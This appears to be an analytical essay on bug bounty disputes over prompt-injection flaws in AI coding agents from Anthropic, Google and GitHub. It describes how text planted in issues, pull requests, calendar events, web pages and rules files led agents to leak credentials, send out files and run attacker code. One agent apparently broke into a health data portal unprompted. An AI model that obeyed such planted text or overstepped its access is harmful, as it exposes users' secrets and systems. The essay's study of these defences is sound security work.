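Bugcrowd rates a leaked key P1 by default. From October 2025, researchers reported leaks of this kind in coding agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub, using variations of the same attack. Anthropic scored the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub closed the report without a reward, then reopened it and paid $500.

### A stranger's text and a project's keys

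All three agents work in GitHub Actions, a service that runs tasks automatically when something happens in a software project. For example, it can test the code when somebody proposes a change (a "pull request") or sort incoming bug reports and requests ("issues"). An agent that does this work needs credentials, such as a paid API key for the model and a GitHub token for access to the project. On a public project, any stranger can usually open an issue or pull request.

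Aonan Guan's *Comment And Control* (2026) describes how a stranger can exploit this by writing instructions into a pull request or an issue. The agent reads them as part of its task, follows them, and publishes the project's credentials somewhere on GitHub where the attacker can collect them. The name is a play on "command and control", the term for the servers attackers use to direct hijacked machines. This attack needs no such server, because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen credentials.

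Guan, a security researcher, found the problem in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed changes for security flaws. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the idea on Google's Gemini CLI Action, which helps projects deal with issues, and GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which writes code to resolve issues that people assign to it. In each case, the project's maintainers had given the agent its credentials for ordinary work, and nobody had asked it to publish them.

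| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot coding agent |
| Where the attacker wrote | Title of a pull request | Title and comments of an issue | Hidden text in an issue |
| What the victim had to do | Nothing | Nothing | Assign the issue to Copilot |
| What leaked in the demonstration | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Gemini API key | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens |
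| What happened to the report | Filed October 2025, paid November 2025 | Accepted and paid before April 15, 2026 | Closed as Informative, reopened, paid March 2026 |
| Severity made public | CVSS 9.4 (Critical) | None | None |
| Reward | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

### A critical flaw for $100

Guan's original report to Anthropic showed only that a stranger could make the agent run a harmless command. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic then asked whether the same technique could steal credentials, and Guan demonstrated that it could. In November, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, paid the $100 and updated the tool's documentation. It also barred the agent from using one command the attack had relied on.

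Anthropic had therefore looked into the worst consequence before it set a score. The payment seems to follow a different rule. Under bounty terms dated May 7, 2026, Anthropic awards $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. It also treats flaws in its GitHub Actions as "non-core" unless the researcher shows that they affect a core asset. The $100 matches the payment exactly, but the terms are six months newer than the payment, so the link is an inference.

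The match isn't perfect, because Anthropic changed the tool as well as the documentation. Perhaps its reviewers saw the blocked command as a minor precaution and the written warning as the main response. They may also have doubted that the report belonged in the program. Anthropic's bounty covers flaws in its "infrastructure and code" and excludes problems with model output, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. A separate disclosure program, which Anthropic (2026) closed to new reports on the same day in May, also excluded adversarial testing of models. An AI code reviewer that follows a stranger's instructions could count as a code flaw or a model problem, because the model made the mistake but the surrounding code gave it the access to act on it.

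If the documentation rule does explain the $100, severity did not affect the amount. Anthropic would pay the same for reporting a weakness that exposes thousands of projects as for one that exposes a handful, provided that it responds to both with a warning. A company can therefore owe less for a serious weakness that it chooses to warn about than for a smaller one that it chooses to fix.

### Informative, then $500

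GitHub gave two reasons for closing the Copilot report as Informative. It said the problem was a known issue without significant security risk, and that its staff couldn't reproduce it. Both can be true if GitHub knew of the general weakness but couldn't make this attack work, but together they left Guan with little to respond to.

He replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to keep such credentials from the agent. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It now called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" and described the money as a thank-you for a thoughtful submission. The report's final status was resolved, although GitHub was still looking for ways to restrict the exposure.

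Guan's reply addressed the point that decides eligibility under GitHub's published terms, at least as of November 2026. GitHub does not reward a report that merely shows that text in an issue can steer Copilot, even if the text is invisible to people. The researcher has to demonstrate a concrete security impact, such as an unauthorized action that bypasses an enforced control. For the coding agent, an eligible report shows it reaching a secret, a network resource or another repository (a project's store of code) outside the one it was working on. Guan had shown the agent getting past a control, which is more than showing that text can steer it. GitHub could still have argued that the agent found only credentials belonging to its own job and never reached anyone else's project.

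The sum suggests how GitHub judged the attack. GitHub's *Rewards Structure* sets out the scale that applied at the time, with examples for each grade.

| Severity | Reward | An example or description close to this case |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $20,000 to $30,000 or more | Accessing another user's data in GitHub Actions |
| High | $10,000 to $20,000 | Using a project's GitHub token to reach high-risk private content outside that project |
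| Medium | $4,000 to $10,000 | Reading or changing limited amounts of data without authorization |
| Low | $617 to $2,000 | Leaking certain kinds of credentials in logs |

A case could be made for several of these rows, but $500 is below all of them. GitHub tells researchers to judge its assessment by the reward and not by the severity displayed on HackerOne. By that standard, GitHub did not consider the flaw even Low. (On July 27, 2026, GitHub (2026) cut the public reward for a Low flaw to a flat $250, so the same $500 would now be twice the Low rate.)

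The $500 may reflect how little the report added to what GitHub already knew. Companies pay bounties for information, and many programs pay nothing for known flaws, so by that standard GitHub was generous. But the people running projects that used Copilot did not know about the problem, and their risk was the same whether or not GitHub's engineers already knew about it.

### Google's $1,337

Google's award is the largest of the three and the hardest to explain. Guan turned to Google's agent only after the attack had worked on Anthropic's, so Google probably received the report after its new AI reward table took effect on October 6, 2025. Even in the lowest product tier, that table allows $10,000 for a leak of sensitive data, and the award is about 13 percent of that amount.

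One possible reason is that the researchers took different credentials. The demonstration against Google's agent published a Gemini API key, while the credentials exposed in the other two included GitHub tokens. A stolen Gemini key mainly lets the thief use the model at the project's expense. A GitHub token can be worse because, depending on its permissions, it may let an attacker read or change the project's code.

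The figure also equals what Google paid under its older rules for abuse reports when both impact and probability were medium. The panel may still think in those terms, or the match may be a coincidence, since 1337 is an old hackers' spelling of "leet", or elite.

### How much the cases really differed

An attacker could trigger Anthropic's and Google's agents just by opening a pull request or an issue. With Copilot, a maintainer first had to assign the attacker's issue to the agent. Microsoft's severity table, which GitHub does not use, can lower a grade for this kind of participation. By the standard of EchoLeak, though, assigning an issue would probably count as ordinary use of the agent. The maintainer also couldn't see the instructions, because GitHub doesn't display that part of the text. The attacker still needs a visible request that somebody will want the agent to handle, so the attack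 will fail on projects where nobody assigns the issue to Copilot.

The risk also depends on a project's settings. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that GitHub Actions, by default, withholds a project's secrets when a pull request comes from a fork, which is an outsider's own copy of the project. A stranger could have stolen secrets through Anthropic's tool only from projects that override this default. The default doesn't protect against text in issues, which the researchers used to attack Google's and GitHub's tools.

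Copilot had more defenses than the others. GitHub added a filter for credentials, a scanner that looks for secrets before the agent publishes its work, and a firewall that limits the agent's network connections. Guan got past all three. That makes his finding more informative about the product, because it showed that protections GitHub relied on did not work together as intended.

The payments are in the order one would expect if they depended on exposure. The attack on Google's agent needed neither a victim's help nor a change to the fork setting, and Google paid the most. The attack on Copilot needed a maintainer to assign the issue. Anthropic's tool leaked what a stranger was targeting only in projects with riskier settings, and Anthropic paid the least. A payment can reasonably reflect these differences in exposure, although a CVSS score doesn't.

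However, exposure did not necessarily decide the amounts. Anthropic's $100 matches a fixed award, and GitHub called its $500 a thank-you. Exposure also doesn't easily explain why all the amounts were so small. Together they total $1,937, less than GitHub's maximum for a single flaw rated Low.

### "Not designed to be hardened"

Anthropic told Guan that its tool, *claude-code-security-review*, "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". This is partly a statement about how projects should use the tool. In its documentation, Anthropic advises running it only on trusted pull requests and recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve every outside contributor's pull request before any automated task starts.

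Several points support this position. No developer can yet promise that a model will ignore every planted instruction, and a plain warning is better than a filter that gives false confidence. The recommended setting would probably have stopped this attack, because a maintainer could have read the instructions in the title. Anthropic's sample configuration also starts the tool in the ordinary way, and GitHub withholds secrets from forks when it starts that way. A stranger therefore could not have stolen an API key from a project that copied the sample and kept GitHub's defaults.

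But a security review tool is arguably most useful on changes from people the project doesn't know, and the warning rules out running it on those changes until a person has looked at them. That person may also miss something, such as the hidden text in the Copilot attack. Anthropic updated its documentation in November 2025, after Guan's report, and projects that had already installed the tool had no particular reason to reread it.

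Guan's main complaint would stand even if one accepted the disclaimer. He compares prompt injection to phishing, which companies have never eliminated, and argues for treating an agent like a new employee who gets access only to what the job requires. Anthropic could limit its reviewer's access this way without making the model immune to prompt injection. Strangers would still sometimes steer the reviewer, but they could steal very little through it.

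Neither Anthropic nor Google took that route at first. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Anthropic had blocked a single command and left the agent's other tools in place, while Google had added cautionary instructions for the model without changing what it could do. He thought the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different wording, although he had not tried to defeat the fix completely. A reviewer that can't run commands may catch fewer flaws, and the disclaimer doesn't address whether narrower access is worth that drawback.

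### Paid reports without public warnings

When Guan published his findings on April 15, 2026, none of the companies had issued a CVE number or a security advisory for them. Guan objected because some projects had "pinned" their agents, meaning they had told GitHub to keep using an older version. He told Lyons that without an advisory, those users "may never know they are vulnerable". The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* adds that automated scanners won't flag a flaw that has no CVE number, and that a thief can do the same damage with a token no matter how they got it.

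The companies did not answer Lyons's questions, so any justification for their silence has to be inferred from how the CVE catalog works. A CVE record normally lists the affected versions and tells users which release is safe. Calling a release safe would mislead users if it only forced the attacker to rephrase an instruction. Copilot's coding agent also runs on GitHub's own infrastructure, so customers have no old version to replace. The Next Web criticizes the companies but accepts that prompt injection fits badly into a system built for bugs in code.

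These are reasonable objections to one kind of record, but much weaker reasons to say nothing. Microsoft obtained a CVE number for EchoLeak even though customers had nothing to install. A vendor can also use an advisory to tell users to upgrade, explain what the upgrade leaves open and list the settings they should check, without promising a complete repair. Anthropic put a similar warning in its documentation, where new users would see it but the users on pinned versions Guan was worried about might not.

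Google published just such an advisory for Gemini CLI nine days after Guan's post, although for other researchers' findings.

### The CVEs that followed

The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), appeared on April 24 with a severity score of 10.0. It covered two weaknesses in Gemini CLI and its GitHub Action. When the program ran unattended, it automatically trusted the settings files in any project folder it was given, so a malicious file could make it run an attacker's code. In a mode that approves every action automatically, it also ignored the limits users had set on its commands. Google fixed both weaknesses and told every project using the action to review its configuration. It gave separate advice for projects that handle text from strangers.

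Google credited Elad Meged of the security firm Novee and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Pillar sent an initial report on April 16 and demonstrated a full attack on April 20, according to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*. The new reports are enough to explain the timing, though the publicity around Guan's work may have made Google act faster.

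Microsoft (2026) told Anthropic on April 29 that a stranger's text could also expose credentials through Claude Code Action, Anthropic's more general tool. Anthropic released a mitigation on May 5.

CVE-2026-54316, published on June 23, concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. CVE-2026-12537, published a day later, covers the settings-file weakness in Gemini CLI. Many people heard of the two records only in August, when Novee presented its research at the Black Hat security conference. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee's attacks worked on the companies' own GitHub projects with default settings, starting from a single issue that any outsider could have written.

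The companies had chosen these settings themselves, so nobody could attribute the leak to a customer's risky choices, a defense the companies had in the earlier case.

More importantly, the researchers had found a different kind of problem. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) traces the Claude Code flaw to a rule that approved an entire website in advance, including pages that anyone could create. An agent influenced by an attacker could use those pages to send data out without asking the user's permission. The record treats prompt injection as a precondition for the attack. The flaw is the overly broad rule, which Anthropic could correct in a numbered release. Superhuman's leak had the same kind of cause.

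The Gemini CLI record is even less like Guan's case. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes a crafted settings file that runs code before the program's protective sandbox starts. The attack works without any error by the model. The 10.0 therefore rates a conventional software flaw in an AI product, and is not evidence that Google had come to regard prompt injection as a maximum-severity problem.

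The published scores for both flaws vary widely.

| Flaw | Score under CVSS 4.0 | Scores under CVSS 3.x |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-54316 (Claude Code) | 6.0 (Medium) | 9.1 (Critical); 5.3 (Red Hat's draft) |
| CVE-2026-12537 (Gemini CLI) | 10.0 (Critical) | 7.8 (High); 10.0 in Google's April advisory, which also covers the ignored command limits |

Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* lists the 9.1, while the 7.8 comes from *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The score in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) is low because Red Hat judged that the attack is complex, needs the victim to take part and harms only confidentiality. It would rise to 7.5 if the attack were judged to be simple and to work without the victim's participation. Under version 3.1, a flaw that harms only confidentiality can't score above 8.6, even if the damage spreads to other components, so the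 9.1 must include some other kind of damage.

The flaw in Claude Code got a catalog number and a score of 6.0 or 9.1, depending on the version of the scoring standard. Guan's attack on Anthropic's code reviewer had scored 9.4 but didn't get a catalog number. Anthropic evidently didn't use severity to decide which one to catalog. A better predictor is whether engineers could identify a faulty rule and the release that fixed it.

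OpenAI's response to Novee fits this pattern. Novee had found that instructions planted during one stage of an automated task could persist in a file and influence a later stage run by Codex. OpenAI separated the stages in its own project and documented the file as an untrusted input. Other projects with the same arrangement had to make the change themselves.

The June records do give some users pinned to old versions the warning Guan wanted, more or less by accident. The Gemini record covers every release of Google's GitHub Action before 0.1.22, including those current when he attacked it, so a scanner that checks for that record should flag them. The Claude record lists only Claude Code, so a project with an old copy of Claude Code Security Review could pass the same check.

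## Reports closed as expected behavior or user responsibility

GitHub closed Guan's report on Copilot as Informative but later reversed its decision and paid. Other companies have turned down reports of an agent acting for an outsider, and the table lists six such cases from 2025 and 2026. The companies and researchers mostly agreed about what the agent had done but disagreed about who was responsible for it.

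| Case | What the agent did | Reason for declining the report | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, hidden text (2025) | Read calendar text that the user could not see | Social engineering | Google planned no fix |
| Claude, file upload (October 2025) | Sent a user's chat to an attacker's account | Model safety issue, out of scope | Anthropic reversed the decision after five days |
| Antigravity, backdoor (November 2025) | Installed a file that ran an attacker's code at every launch | Known issue, intended behavior | Google reopened the report the same day |
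| Claude desktop extensions (February 2026) | Ran code named in a calendar event | The user installed the tools and gave permission | Anthropic declined to act |
| Model Context Protocol (2026) | In one coding tool, ran an attacker's command after a visit to a website | Expected, by design | The coding tool got a CVE number, and the protocol kept its design |
| Claude Code auto mode (August 2026) | Ran an attacker's code after a request to summarize a web page | A convenience feature, not a security guarantee | Anthropic closed the report as Informative |

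### The user gave permission

A Claude desktop extension is a small program that lets Claude use files and software on a person's computer. It installs with one click and runs with the user's full privileges. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, by the security firm LayerX, describes a calendar event called "Task Management" that contained instructions to download a software project and run it. When the user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude passed the event's text to an extension that can run commands, and ran the code.

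LayerX scored the flaw 10.0, the maximum. Anthropic replied that the flaw fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is supposed to withstand. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*) that a victim must have installed the tools on purpose and let them run without prompts. The company said people should be as careful with these tools as with any other third-party software.

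That answer doesn't fit this case, because the extensions did what they were supposed to do. It would be a good answer if an extension were malicious, since no company can vouch for everything its customers install. Here, the user had trusted a calendar tool and a tool for running commands, but had never decided to trust whoever wrote the calendar event. LayerX argues that calendar text should never reach a program that runs commands unless the user has agreed at least once. Some people may well want a calendar reminder to start a backup, but being asked once would be a small inconvenience for them.

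LayerX's CVSS base score of 10.0 can also be criticized. The attack needs a calendar connection, a tool that runs commands and a user who has turned the prompts off. LayerX counts more than 10,000 active users of the affected extensions, but presumably fewer meet all three conditions. A CVSS base score does not take into account how many people are exposed.

Anthropic does accept some reports about trust. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, outsiders reported several flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026, and three of them let a project's files run code before the user had answered the question "Do you trust this folder?" Anthropic fixed these by making the program wait for the answer. The company seems to take responsibility for what happens before the user agrees, and to leave the user responsible for much of what happens afterward. Engineers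 can test whether a program follows this rule, but the rule works less well if users agree without much thought, and Anthropic's own data suggest that they often do. Users of Claude Code approved about 93 percent of permission prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

In February 2026, the month of LayerX's report, Anthropic ran an exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had started the task personally, Claude had about as much permission as an agent can get. Anthropic still listed the result among the risks it had missed, rather than attributing it only to user error, and concluded that only limits on files and network connections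 would have stopped the theft. Those limits would also help a user whose calendar contains a stranger's commands.

Consent is weaker still when the product cannot work as intended without it. Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent, has the user choose whether to trust each new project. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) found that if the user says no, the agent never finishes loading.

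A user can approve an action without being shown what it really is. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) describes a demonstration in which instructions hidden in a web page made Antigravity's agent read a secret key and send it to a server the researchers controlled. The agent stopped to ask for permission, but it described the action as generating a "visual debug token" and showed neither the command nor the destination. The user in this demonstration was unusually trusting and had told the agent to do whatever an unfamiliar page said, but still approved only that description. The argument that the user gave permission is sound when the user saw the real action and could have refused it.

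### The attack is social engineering

Some text characters are invisible on a screen, but a language model can still read them. Security researchers call hiding instructions in these characters "ASCII smuggling". *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni at the security firm FireTail, showed that a calendar invitation could display the title "Meeting" to a person but contain different text for Gemini, which might then read out false details to its user.

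Google declined to treat this as a security bug. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes the company as saying the attack "can only result in social engineering". According to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, users therefore have to protect themselves.

Google has a reasonable case if Gemini only produces text, because the victim still has to believe the false detail and act on it, as with an ordinary phishing email. Stripping out invisible characters also wouldn't stop an attacker from hiding text in other ways, such as the white letters on a white background in Radware's email.

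However, a person can look at a phishing email and become suspicious. Someone who checks this invitation sees only "Meeting" and gets the false version from an assistant they have reason to trust. Defending against the technique was also possible, since BGR reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted it in FireTail's tests, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not.

Whether "only" is accurate depends on which tools the model has. Nassi and colleagues had already used a calendar invitation to make Gemini open windows. In November 2025, Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who publishes as Embrace The Red, tested hidden characters in Antigravity. His *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that the agent obeyed invisible instructions in a source file and tried to download and run a program. The attack did not require deceiving a person. If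 "social engineering" also covers deceiving an agent, the term describes the attacker's method but doesn't indicate how much damage the attack can do.

### The company already knew

Mindgard reported the flaw it found in Antigravity on November 19, 2025, the day after Google released the product. A software project can include a file of rules for the agent. Mindgard wrote one that made the agent replace a settings file shared by all projects as soon as the user typed anything, even "hi". From then on, Antigravity ran the attacker's command every time it started, whichever project was open. Uninstalling and reinstalling Antigravity did not stop this.

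Two days later, Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and cited a public list of known issues. The list had two entries, one for leaks through prompt injection and one for commands that the agent runs in a terminal. In the second entry, Google asked researchers to report any attack that worked with automatic commands switched off, and Mindgard's did. Mindgard pointed this out and Google reopened the report the same day.

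On November 25, Google broadened the entry on leaks. Mindgard published its account that day and objected that Google had told nobody about the change. Google then wrote that it had passed the flaw to the product team. It said it did not think the flaw was severe enough for a reward, but that its panel would take a closer look.

Mindgard also argued that this was not prompt injection, because Antigravity treats the rules file as a trusted source of instructions. That is debatable, since an attacker wrote the file and the agent obeyed it. Persistence is the better argument, because the user had trusted one project and the attacker gained a foothold in all of the user's projects.

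A company has good grounds not to pay for reports of flaws it already knows about, and listing those flaws publicly also warns users, which many private closures do not. But a flaw on the list earns no bounty, Willison notes. When a company writes or expands the list after reports have begun to arrive, researchers can't easily tell whether it means to warn users or to avoid paying.

Some of Antigravity's problems were already known in Windsurf, another coding tool whose code Google had licensed. Embrace The Red had reported leaks in Windsurf in May 2025, and Rehberger found that they still worked in Antigravity six months later. Google put such leaks on its list and said it was working on fixes. Google's prior knowledge of the leaks is a reason to withhold a reward, but it does not make them less severe, and it makes the delay in fixing them harder to defend.

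In a later report to Google, Pillar Security showed a way to run an attacker's code even in Antigravity's Secure Mode, which cautious users would choose to prevent that. Pillar reported it on January 6, 2026, and Google patched it on February 28 and paid a bounty, according to CyberScoop. The cause was still an agent that treated content as instructions, but Google seems to have handled this report very differently because the attack got past a specific protection Google had promised. Guan's argument to GitHub about its credential filter worked for much the same reason.

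This gives companies an awkward incentive to promise less. If a product has a strict mode, a researcher who shows that it fails has a valid report, but the same behavior wouldn't count as a failure in a product whose company never promised to prevent it.

Anthropic's auto mode lets Claude Code act without asking the user each time, while a classifier model checks proposed actions and tries to block the dangerous ones. In August 2026, Rehberger showed that a request to summarize a web page could end with the agent running an attacker's code. Each step looked harmless by itself. The attack relied on Claude refusing to run a suspicious program from the site and writing its own tool instead, because that tool loaded a file the attacker had supplied.

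The researcher tried three versions of the attack five times each, and The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* gives success rates of 60 to 80 percent, which means ten or eleven successes in 15 runs. The sample is small, and an attack that works half the time would succeed at least ten times in about 15 percent of such tests. The results are still strong evidence that the attack often works.

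Anthropic answered that auto mode was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, it is a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier", not a security guarantee. Crosley agrees with Anthropic in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, arguing that a classifier can't be expected to catch every chain of innocent-looking steps and that the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and controlling its network access. Rehberger recommends the same protection.

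A limitation is a fair reason to close a report if the company has explained it to users as plainly as it does to the researcher. Anthropic's reply to Rehberger was plainer than its publicity. The company made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans from August 14. A few weeks earlier, Cat Wu of Anthropic had said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). A user who heard that would reasonably rely on auto mode for security. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) contrasts Rehberger's result with the company's bold claims.

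### Nobody could reproduce it

GitHub told Guan that its staff could not reproduce his attack. Researchers also have trouble reproducing their own attacks. In October 2025, Rehberger's attack to make Claude send out a user's files worked on the first attempt and then failed for some time. Claude had started treating part of the text as suspicious, and he had to rewrite it before the attack worked reliably again, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. A reviewer who tested an early draft while it was failing could have truthfully reported that the attack did not work.

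"We could not reproduce this" is a sound reason to ask for more evidence, and bounty programs would be overwhelmed if they couldn't ask. But it is a weak reason to close a report for good when the product's model responds differently from one run to the next. Google handled this better with the reopened Antigravity report. It asked which review setting Mindgard had used, and Mindgard could answer in one sentence that the attack worked with all of them.

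### It is someone else's component

MCP, the standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets an application start a tool by running a command from a settings file. The firm OX Security found that this can be dangerous when an agent can edit the file. In Windsurf, a malicious website could get the agent to add a command, which Windsurf ran immediately without a click or approval. According to TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Anthropic, which created the protocol, said this was expected behavior, as did Microsoft and the software company LangChain. They argued that a universal standard has to be flexible, so developers must decide for themselves which commands to allow.

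That position has merit, because starting programs is normal for software, and Windsurf was the product that let a website's text change its settings without the user's approval. The Windsurf flaw received its own number, CVE-2026-30615, which puts the warning where Windsurf users will find it.

The argument weakens as the same mistake appears in more products. OX documented ten CVEs in projects that build on the protocol. If each developer has to discover the danger separately, some will miss it, whereas a safer default in the shared code would protect them all. Anthropic could offer one and still let developers turn it off. The change might break existing tools, which is a fair concern when deciding whether to make it but should not affect the severity grade.

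Responsibility can also be unclear within a single company. In the attack that Rehberger struggled to repeat, the user asked Claude to summarize a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them, saving the user's last conversation to a file and uploading it to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude could connect only to a short list of approved addresses, but the list included Anthropic's.

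Rehberger reported this on October 25, 2025, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope because it considered the problem a model safety issue. He answered that it was a security issue because the attack involved an adversary, whereas safety protects people from accidents. On October 30, Anthropic agreed that such leaks were in scope and said a mistake in its process had led to the closure.

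Vendors' policies help explain the confusion. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. Data access and authorization flaws were among the issues vendors accepted most consistently, while they most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations. A reviewer could classify a hijacked agent's upload as either a data access flaw or a model problem. Only 18 percent of the vendors mentioned AI risks in their policies, so most reviewers have no written rule for deciding.

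In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor used the same route to steal files from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Willison (2026) reported the finding on January 14 in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Anthropic later closed the route in Cowork by checking which account a request belongs to as well as where it is going. Rehberger had proposed nearly the same fix in October, suggesting that Claude be able to reach only the logged-in user's account.

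Although Anthropic first filed the report under model behavior, it described a gap that engineers could fix without changing the model. The mistaken closure lasted only five days, and it would be unfair to blame it for the later flaw in Cowork. But a reviewer who asks only whether the model misbehaved will miss such fixes.

LayerX and others want companies to agree on who protects what. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing, when customers were unsure which protections the provider supplied. A written division of duties would have helped with the desktop extensions, where CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) found that even Anthropic did not dispute the facts. But such a division would not determine the severity grade,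 because the customer's computer is just as compromised even if the company is right that the customer should have changed a setting.

### How far trained raters agree

Some disagreement would remain even if companies had no stake in the answer. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Julia Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score common kinds of software flaw. The participants were inconsistent on several of the judgments that make up a score, including for some of the most widespread flaws. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68 percent gave different severity ratings to the same flaws they had rated before.

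That second result is more troubling. Two reviewers may differ because they work for different companies or imagine different customers, but these raters disagreed with their own earlier ratings. A researcher who gets Medium instead of High need not assume bad faith, because the same reviewer might have rated the report differently on another day.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of agent flaws. The evidence consists of single cases, such as the Claude Code flaw that different bodies scored from 5.3 to 9.1, or the desktop extensions flaw, which LayerX scored 10.0 and Anthropic did not accept as a vulnerability. Raters probably agree less on agent flaws than on ordinary ones, because they also have to decide what the user had authorized. This would be fairly easy to test by giving several dozen reviewers the same ten reports, with company names removed, and asking them to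 rate the severity of each and decide whether it is in scope. If reviewers agreed on severity but not on scope, clearer scope rules would help more than another scoring formula.

### What the flood of reports changes

Reviewers had much more to read in 2026, and Apple, like GitHub and Google, changed its program in response. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) describes how Apple limited the number of open reports in August because unchecked AI findings had filled its queue.

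Some of the reports in this flood are valid. Epoch AI found that the number of serious published flaws spiked in 2026. The earlier monthly record was roughly 490 flaws rated High or Critical. Epoch AI attributes at least some of the increase to AI making flaws easier to find, though more people may also be looking. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing, its bug-hunting effort, has found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A program therefore can't solve its problem by ignoring every report that AI helped write.

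This pressure probably makes things harder for people who report agent flaws, which already take longer to check than most conventional ones. Reviewers can clear a full queue fastest by matching reports to a list of known issues or a line in the scope rules, and Mindgard and Rehberger received those reasons for closure in 2025. A cap on open reports could add to the problem if disputed reports count toward it, because a researcher who argues with the company would have one less slot for new findings. Private programs might favor people with a long record of accepted reports over a newcomer who has found something unusual.

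Still, the surge in reports can't explain the disputes by itself. Before the program changes of 2026, Google had already declined to fix the hidden-text problem in Gemini and wrongly closed the Antigravity report, and Anthropic had wrongly closed the report on file uploads. In August 2026, Anthropic gave Rehberger a considered position on auto mode, which an overloaded reviewer would be unlikely to write. Testing whether companies have become stricter would require the share of agent reports that each one accepted before and after the surge, which they don't appear to publish.

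### The disputes nobody hears about

All six cases are public because a researcher chose to write about them. Researchers who accept a company's reason for closing a report have little to publish, and those who are paid may stay quiet or write a short note that no news outlet covers. Public disputes may therefore make companies look more dismissive than they are.

Many of the writers also have something to sell. LayerX, Mindgard and FireTail are security companies, and they get good publicity from a maximum score or a flaw that a famous company "won't fix". This is a reason to treat the scores they assign with more caution than the behavior they record. It doesn't make their demonstrations wrong, and Anthropic didn't dispute what LayerX had shown. The AI companies' reasons for closing reports are often available only as a sentence or two that the researcher has quoted or paraphrased.

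In August 2025, Rehberger published a report almost every day under the title "The Month of AI Bugs", including successes as well as complaints. By the middle of the month he had covered ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules and several other tools, according to Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) states that vendors had fixed many of the flaws, though some had not responded. Rehberger chose the targets and is unusually skilled, so his results can't give an industry-wide acceptance rate, but they do show that refusal is far from the only outcome.

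Some failures may also stay hidden because researchers give up after a closure or fear losing access to a private program if they complain. About 95 of the 264 vendors in the policy study (36 percent) had no established disclosure policy. Someone who finds that one of these vendors' agents leaks email may not know where to report it, so the leak may never appear among closed reports.

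## Three test incidents graded under every scheme

Most of these disputes were about one company's decision on one report, so we can't tell from them how another company would have graded the same behavior. We can compare the rules directly by grading the same three incidents under each scheme. Two of the incidents are invented and the third is real.

- **Incident A:** A stranger's email makes an assistant forward the user's private mail to the stranger. The user clicks nothing, and the attack works in 8 of 10 trials.
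- **Incident B:** A shared document makes an agent permanently delete the user's files. The user approves one request first, and the attack works in 3 of 10 trials.
- **Incident C:** In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody had attacked the agent.

In A and B, the agent is the company's main consumer assistant (Gemini, the consumer version of Copilot or ChatGPT's agent), and the researcher submits a complete report. For C, each row shows the grade for the same behavior by that company's own agent. The Bugcrowd rows apply to a customer that has kept the default ratings. Google's amounts exclude bonuses.

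| Incident and program | In scope? | Grade | Likely payment | Main judgment call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Google | Yes | S2 (data exfiltration) | Up to $15,000 | Is forwarding mail also a rogue action, worth up to $20,000? |
| A, Microsoft | Yes | Critical | $8,000 to $20,000 | Which type of flaw is it? |
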